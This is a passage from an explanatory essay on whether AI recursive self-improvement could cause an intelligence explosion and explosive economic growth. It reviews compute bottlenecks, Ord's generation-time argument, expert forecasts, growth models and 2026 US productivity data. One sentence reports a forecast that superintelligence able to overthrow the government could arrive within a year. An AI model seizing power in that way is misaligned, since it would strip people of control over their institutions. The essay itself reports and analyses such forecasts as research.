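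Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, since a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy more of whichever gets cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with the models. Research would become more expensive with each generation of models if researchers had to test ideas at nearly full size. If they can test an idea for a large model on a small one, better AI could get more out of the same chips by choosing its experiments well.

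Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare the results. This would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

Computing could also limit progress by restricting which algorithms are useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025) that the algorithms for the main stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements, in other words, pay off fully only in a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

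$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computation used for training. If $T$ is 100, improving $A$ from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving $A$ further to 1,000 adds nothing until $T$ also increases. A loop that improved only algorithms would therefore stall, however good its researchers were.

Past progress may exaggerate this limit. Laboratories expected their training runs to keep growing, so they looked for algorithms that suited large runs. If they had been short of chips, they might have found more algorithms that work well in small runs, which university researchers with little computing power already look for. AI systems working with a fixed number of chips would also have reason to look for them.

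Cunningham and colleagues also warn that estimates of the computation used to train models released since 2024 are uncertain. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the gain in capability that extra computation does not explain. If they overestimate how fast training runs have grown, algorithms have improved faster than they think, which means the return to research is higher and the 15% threshold is lower.

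A company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips, which forms another feedback loop. Revenue at the leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year. This loop is slower than the software loop because companies need time to raise money, build data centres and find electricity. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

According to Lorica, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an immediate shortage of computing power. However, METR says much of the evidence Anthropic removed from its public report had several plausible interpretations, and a limit could still appear when AI does far more of the work.

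### How long each generation takes

Even a loop above the threshold would not make AI capability infinite unless it also became extremely fast. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go round the loop once. For a language model, this could be the time AI researchers need to design and train a successor and put it to work on the next one.

Suppose that each generation of AI takes six months and squares the capability of the one before, on a scale that starts at 2. After three years, or six generations, capability has risen to about 18 quintillion. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite on every date, because only a finite number of generations have passed and each added a finite amount.

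Growth without limit in finite time therefore requires infinitely many generations to fit into that time. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into 24 months. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite journey. Generation times can shrink towards zero and still fail to meet the condition. If successive generations take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on, with the *n*th taking 12/*n* months, about 80 fit into the first five years, but the total time grows without limit as more are added.

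Once the Zeno condition holds, the size of each improvement hardly matters, because adding the same small amount in every generation is enough to reach infinity. This is hard to see in the usual equations, which treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain helped with the next one immediately.

Ord also uses the letter $r$ for a different quantity, the power to which performance is raised in the equation

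$$\dot{A} = kA^r$$

Suppose that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their joint output by $2^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ (lambda) is below 1 if they duplicate some of one another's work. When AI does all the research, Ord's power is $1 + \lambda - \beta$, while the return to research is $\lambda/\beta$. Both equal 1 when $\lambda = \beta$, so acceleration starts at the same point on either measure. The two measures otherwise differ. For example, when $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the return to research is 2 and Ord's power is 1.5. Forethought's return of 1.2 corresponds to a power of about 1.17 if researchers do not duplicate work.

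In practice, every loop probably has a minimum generation time. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system, so the gains soon run out. Training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips could take decades. Ord expects growth to speed up while AI is shortening the generation time, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

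Burtsev's model gives a similar speed limit. If an improvement's effect grows by half in each round of development and a round takes six months, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, no matter how many researchers or chips a laboratory has.

Ord's argument also limits what Cunningham and colleagues' test can show, because the test measures the loop's strength at one time, while growth to infinity depends on how the loop behaves at every later level of capability. A product above 1 would be evidence of acceleration now, but it could fall below 1 later, as in a growth spurt. Society could still have trouble keeping up long before anything became infinite. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and it stayed at that speed, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

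### Forecasts

In a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) how likely the rate of AI progress was to triple by 2029. At that rate, each year would bring as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. Cunningham and colleagues report a median estimate of 20% from the experts and 8% from the superforecasters. METR later estimated a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which came sooner than those odds would suggest, though that estimate uses a different measure and covers only one company.

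In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously. This forecast of full automation could come true without self-sustaining acceleration if computing power limited the research. By October Clark was more definite. Introducing his speech to a meeting of the International Monetary Fund, Clark (2026) wrote in the newsletter *Import AI 477* that the world was in the early stages of the singularity.

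Others expect AI research to follow the same path as mathematics. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and that one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many answers that a computer can check and many gains that come from persistence and from combining known ideas. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, by 2030. The comparison is strongest for the thinking that research requires. However, AI researchers often have to train a new model to check an idea, which mathematicians don't have to do to check a proof.

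Some expect a much earlier date. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates from METR's findings and concludes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Paul Christiano, who argued against Garfinkel that long-run growth follows a smooth curve, has since joined OpenAI's board. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

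Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, debated this question in November 2026 with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecasts. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that even a 20% chance called for a serious plan.

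Their forecasts for the next year are much further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any game on the Steam video-game store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

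## Whether faster AI progress would speed up the whole economy

Faster AI progress raises economic growth only if AI does work that people pay for or invents things that make other work more productive. An AI system that could beat any video game would add almost nothing to national income, while one that folded everybody's laundry would add somewhat more. A laboratory's AI could therefore improve itself faster and faster while the economy kept growing at 2% a year.

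In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model AI research and the economy together. They ask how much of the work AI must do before growth becomes explosive, by which they mean that the growth rate keeps rising.

### The condition for explosive growth

The number of AI workers an economy can run depends on how much it spends on chips, how much computing each dollar buys and how efficiently the software uses that computing. If all three double, the number of AI workers rises eightfold.

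Now suppose that the number of AI workers rises by 1%, and follow the extra work through the economy.

- In software research, AI does a share $f_S$ of the tasks, so research effort rises by $f_S$%. Dividing by $\beta_S$, the rate at which software gets harder to improve, gives the gain in software efficiency.
- In chip research, the gain in computing per dollar is $f_C/\beta_C$ in the same way.
- In production, AI does a share $f_P$ of the work that people used to do. Labour earns about 60% of income, so output rises by $0.6 f_P$% at first. Firms put part of the extra output into buildings and machines, and once these have caught up, the total gain is $f_P$%.
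- In general research, which covers every field except software and chips, AI raises productivity by $f_G/\beta_G$%. Extra buildings and machines magnify this gain too, so output rises by $f_G/(0.6\,\beta_G)$%.

Higher output pays for more chips, and better chips and software get more AI workers out of the same money. If the four gains add up to more than 1%, the second round is bigger than the first, the third is bigger still, and growth keeps accelerating. The condition is

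$$f_P + \frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_C}{\beta_C} + \frac{f_G}{0.6\,\beta_G} > 1$$

The table uses the values of $\beta$ from earlier: 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy as a whole.

| Where AI does the work | Weight in the condition | Share of tasks needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Production only | 1 | 100% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
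| General research only | 0.54 | Cannot reach it |
| Everywhere equally | 7.54 | 13% |

The bottom row matches the 13% threshold that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain summary of their work. Software research alone only just reaches the threshold. A fully automated software laboratory would be above it with $\beta_S$ at 0.9 and below it with $\beta_S$ at 1.1, which is why Forethought put the odds for the software-only loop at about even.

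This result depends mostly on chip research, where a given amount of automation has five times as much effect as it does in production. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about ten. But the estimate of 0.2 for $\beta_C$ may be out of date. If $\beta_C$ is 0.4, chip research alone would need 40% automation, and the threshold for the whole economy would rise from 13% to 20%.

Growth rises well before the threshold, slowly at first and then steeply. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate. By the formula above, automating 12% would multiply it by about nine.

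### Cars and early electronics in the model

For the age of cars and early electronics, all four shares can be set to zero, which makes the left side of the condition zero. Machines took over many tasks in those years, but the model already counts those tasks in the 40% of income that goes to capital, and its shares cover only work that people still did. Better cars and chips add no researchers, so growth settles at a steady rate that depends on how fast the number of human researchers rises.

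Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, imagines an economist at the end of the 1960s who predicts that growth is about to double. The forecast would have been reasonable, because more people were going to university, calculation was getting cheaper, and computers were helping to design better computers. Instead, American growth slumped. The model is consistent with this slump, because more educated people and cheaper calculation do not create a feedback loop unless machines can take over the researchers' own work.

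The share for chip research should be slightly above zero, since simulators and layout programs did some of it. But even if chips had done half of the research on chips, output in the model would have grown no faster as long as AI's shares of production and general research were zero. Chips would have improved faster and faster, but they would not have done any other work. The condition therefore shows whether the number of AI workers will explode, but whether economic growth also speeds up depends on what those workers can do.

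### The six-year simulation

In Davidson and colleagues' best-known simulation, AI does all the research on software and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. The four terms then add up to 1.33, and the model's output reaches infinity within six years. They matched the simulation to recent trends in AI, such as the doubling of the stock of AI computing power every seven months since 2022.

About three-quarters of the excess over 1 comes from that 5% of chip research, so the result again depends on chips continuing to improve substantially with extra research effort. The date also depends on how far the economy is above the threshold. Davidson and colleagues warn that if the economy is only just above it, many decades could pass before anything dramatic happens. They call the six-year figure an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation.

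The model also leaves out weak links, because it sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. If σ is lower, each extra AI worker adds less than the one before.

If σ is 0.5 and AI does 13% of the tasks everywhere, the economy is at the threshold. If the number of AI workers then rises tenfold and they take over no new tasks, AI's weight in output falls from 13% to 1.5%. The sum in the condition drops from 1 to about 0.1, and the acceleration stops. A hundredfold rise cuts AI's weight to 0.15%.

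AI can restore its weight by taking over more tasks. In this example, it would need to do about a third of all tasks by the time its workforce had grown tenfold, and 60% by the time it had grown a hundredfold. Davidson and colleagues therefore conclude that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

At the current pace, AI computing power grows tenfold in about two years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. At that rate, going from 13% of tasks to a third would take about 12 years. If AI spreads through the economy at the historical pace, weak links, the tasks that still depend on people, will prevent explosive growth. They will not prevent it if AI spreads through most occupations as fast as it spread through programming at Anthropic, which took little more than a year.

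Jones and Tonetti's model cannot settle on its own whether faster AI progress would speed up the whole economy. Coey objects that it puts ideas about AI and all other ideas into a single stock, so it cannot represent AI improving itself. Davidson and colleagues do separate the two. Coey also doubts that the relationship between research and new ideas, which Jones and Tonetti estimate from the last forty years, would stay the same once AI did the research. That objection applies equally to the values of $\beta$ in the table.

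GATE, a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, produces explosive growth almost as readily. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that automating about 30% of tasks in GATE can push growth above 20% a year, though they find some of the model's near-term output implausible. When models produce enormous growth from modest automation, it could mean that explosive growth is closer than people think, or that the models leave out whatever would prevent it.

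### Replacing labour in general

Many economists who take explosive growth seriously put less weight on self-improvement than on AI's potential to replace every kind of human labour, including work outside research. They think this potential would distinguish AI from the car.

Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic theory of machines that can do essentially all work. They found that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

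Production matters so much because investment runs into diminishing returns when machines are added without workers. In an economy where labour earns 60% of income, doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by only 32%, because there are not enough people to use the new machines. Another doubling costs twice as much and again adds 32%. Richer countries therefore cannot grow faster just by saving more.

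If machines did all the work, including building more machines, twice as many machines would produce twice as much. If machines worth $100 produce $30 worth of goods a year, their owners spend $10 of that on new machines, and $4 worth of old ones wears out, the stock of machines grows by 6% a year indefinitely, even without new ideas. If research then makes every machine twice as productive and the owners still reinvest a third of output, growth rises to 16%. Machines that build more machines therefore raise the growth rate, and it keeps rising if they also keep improving themselves.

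An AI-driven acceleration in growth would break two of the regularities economists call the Kaldor facts: steady growth and a stable split of income between workers and owners. Trammell and Korinek expect labour's share to fall sharply, but wages could rise or fall. If output rose tenfold, total pay would double if labour's share fell from 60% to 12%, but halve if it fell to 3%.

The four-part condition gives a similar answer for production, where full automation alone just reaches the threshold. For research, the answer depends on which kinds AI automates. General research has a weight of 0.54, so automating all of it is not enough to reach the threshold. Automating software and chip research as well raises the sum to 6.5, far above the threshold, but the sum could be much lower if σ is low or if chips have become harder to improve.

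Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI would let an economy build workers as it builds machines. Their argument also depends on AI replacing human workers in all kinds of work. If technology stays the same, doubling the number of AI workers and machines doubles output. If some of the new workers improve the technology, output more than doubles.

The obvious difficulty is that land, minerals and energy are limited. Suppose these inputs account for 10% of income. Doubling everything else then multiplies output by 1.87. Doubling the research effort, with $\beta$ at 3.1, also improves technology by a factor of 1.25, so output rises by a factor of 2.3 in total. Because output more than doubles, growth would still accelerate until the scarce inputs accounted for about a third of income. Their share could rise that far as everything else became plentiful.

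Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, scarce inputs and people's preference for goods and services that other people provide. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but did not think anyone could be highly confident in explosive growth. Regulation worried them more than most of the other objections, since governments can ban machines from doing jobs they do well.

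80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that AI could speed up the economy by replacing human labour, even if software research turns out to have poor returns. The best-known feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms, might run its course in months. Others would take five to 20 years but could still speed up social change by a factor of ten or more, without requiring superintelligence. They would require what the article calls a true AI worker, which current language models are not.

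### If AI excels only at research that is easy to check

AI has made its fastest progress where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and making training code run faster. It could go on to do nearly all of this work without becoming much better at nursing, plumbing or running a clinical trial.

Under this condition, AI's share of software research would be close to 1, and its share of chip research might reach 20%, since much of chip design happens on computers. The loop inside the technology industry could be well above the threshold. But that loop affects national income through AI's shares of production and general research, which would stay small.

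Suppose the work AI can do makes up 5% of all costs in the economy, and within ten years AI does a thousand times as much of that work. If σ is 1, output ends up 41% higher, which adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth. If σ is 0.5, output ends up 5% higher, which adds half a point a year, about half the size of the surge in growth from computers after 1995.

New knowledge might raise these figures. A proof or an algorithm can be useful in many industries at once, and better simulations might help a chemist choose which compounds to try first. But someone still has to make the compound, test it on patients and get a regulator to approve it. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that a large increase in ideas from non-human scientists would still face barriers to implementation, and notes that countries have already added many human researchers.

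The best argument against a lasting gap between narrow and broad AI is that narrow AI might be good at AI research. A system that excelled at writing and testing training code might discover how to train a system that learns ordinary jobs. Self-improvement would then matter because it led to the replacement of labour in general, and the two explanations of why AI is different would be nearly the same. However, to check whether a new method produces a system that can do a nurse's or manager's job well, researchers need results from hospitals and offices, which arrive slowly. Nobody knows yet how much an AI system could learn about such jobs from text, video and simulation.

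### Growth of 4% to 5%

Some economists accept that AI capabilities are exploding but still expect the economy to respond slowly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this is not a forecast. The people they disagree with include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could bring growth of 10% to 15% a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who has advised people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read Douglas's statement as meaning growth of 100% a year.

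Moll and Imas recommend estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years and calculating the growth rate from that, because rates that sound small compound into very large changes.

| Annual growth | How many times richer after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 51 | 2,600 |

Checking whether a growth forecast implies absurd incomes is a useful way to catch careless forecasts, but incomes that seem absurd are not evidence about AI. People who had known only farming would also have found today's incomes absurd.

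Their main argument is that explosive growth needs five things to happen together:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of shifting to things that still need people or scarce materials.
3. Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. No cyberattack involving AI destroys a great deal of value.
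5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Recursive self-improvement appears only at the end of this list. If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 17%. They are not independent, though, because AI good enough to automate research would probably automate other work quickly as well. The five are also probably not all necessary. On Trammell and Korinek's account, growth would still rise dramatically without the fifth if machines took over production.

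The second and third conditions are harder to dismiss. If music, software and legal advice become nearly free, people may spend the savings on houses, restaurants and care, where machines do less of the work. The same shift kept computers' share of income at a few per cent while computers improved 100-million-fold.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, Moll thinks AI insiders extrapolate from their own industry to the rest of the economy, much as German industry insiders did in the 2022 gas crisis. Anthropic's economists are more cautious than its chief executive. In their mildest scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did. In the middle one, the economy grows at twice its normal rate, and growth reaches 15% a year only in the extreme one. Their model assumes that somebody buys everything AI helps to produce,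 so it leaves out the third of Moll and Imas's conditions.

Moll and Imas have bet that American income per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would still win if growth reached 12%, so the bet tests only the most extreme predictions.

Their baseline growth of 4% to 5% a year for 15 years would be well above the 3% ceiling that Ramani and Wang draw from history, and it would make people about twice as rich by 2041. Charles Jones expects weak links to delay AI's effects for decades, but he also thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% a year if AI removed nearly all of them.

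Most forecasters expect AI to speed up growth only modestly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, people with strong forecasting records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically assume for the medium run. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Benjamin Jones supports such caution by noting that growth has risen by about three percentage points before, but never by 30.

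### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the sceptical view its best-known name in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI will change the economy over decades and that people can stay in control of it. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

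Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. A laboratory can improve a method in a week, but a hospital takes far longer to start using it because it has to find out how the system fails, decide who is responsible and retrain its staff. They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

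If they are right, faster recursive self-improvement inside the laboratories would mostly add to the inventions that nobody is using yet. Some of the adoption figures support them. According to Nolan, 56.1% of the American businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp were paying for AI in August 2026, only 0.4 percentage points more than in July. Ramp's economist thinks that, apart from coding agents, AI companies have not yet built a product that makes most office workers much more productive. Anthropic's Jack Clark expects the technology to progress very fast but to spread more slowly than most people assume.

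*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argues that people have taken up AI unusually fast, often at work and without waiting for their employers to reorganise, and that no strict speed limit applies to progress in AI itself. AI laboratories are the clearest case, because they can use a new model in their own research the day it is ready. Their self-improvement loop therefore does not depend on how quickly hospitals, courts or schools adopt it.

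The argument that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can improve itself holds for AI research but only partly for the economy. Electric motors could not redesign factories to make use of them, and managers took decades to do it. AI can help with its own adoption by connecting old computer systems, writing procedures and training staff, and a company made up mostly of AI workers would have no old procedures to replace. But an AI agent cannot grant itself a medical licence or shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. How much faster the economy would adopt AI therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from work that AI could do, and how much from the need for permission and trust, which it could not supply.

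Economists and technologists have barely changed each other's minds. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that they disagree less about AI than about their starting assumptions. Someone who starts with a century of 2% growth needs very strong evidence to expect 20%, while someone who starts with a machine that can do any job asks what would hold it back.

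### American growth in late 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate assumes the quarter's pace lasts a whole year, and the economy actually grew by about 1.1% in those three months. Growth also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. It was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

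Some of this growth comes from building AI. The first estimate for the quarter put growth at 3.4%. In that estimate, investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and software spending at 9.6% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Consumer spending also rose, at 3.8%, so AI was not the only cause.

Data centre construction makes economic growth figures hard to interpret. Statisticians count a new data centre as output when a company builds it, whether or not the models inside ever make anyone more productive. Construction adds to growth only when spending on it rises. If companies spend $700 billion in each of two years, the second year's spending contributes nothing to that year's growth.

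Imports offset the contribution of AI investment to GDP. A company that buys $10 billion of foreign chips adds $10 billion to investment, but statisticians subtract $10 billion for imports, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged. Rainey reports that chip imports reduced growth in the third quarter, and that data centres displaced home building, which fell at a 3.3% rate.

The statistics may also miss part of what AI contributes. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that companies often record the cost of training a model as a running expense, although the model may be useful for years. The figures can therefore overstate AI's immediate effect, because of the spending on buildings and equipment, and understate the benefits that spread to other firms. Trammell warns more broadly that GDP and prosperity are only loosely connected over long periods, and that the better of two possible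 futures may often be the one with slower GDP growth.

Output per hour is a better guide than GDP to whether AI is making people more productive, though data centre construction affects it as well. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the highest since 2020, and by 2.4% over the whole year. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. It is still below the 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004, when computers helped to raise it.

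Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* starts from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology companies invested in 2025, and the forecast that they would roughly double it in 2026. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In their model, spending on this scale makes sense if the companies see a good chance of a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. Such a boom could happen without raising growth in the rest of the economy by nearly as much.

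If machines were replacing labour in general, workers' share of income should be falling, and it is. Labour's share of business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the BLS's series began in 1947. But the share was falling long before language models existed, and a jump in profits can lower it for a few quarters. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year, so any effect AI is having on the American economy has not yet reached that sector.
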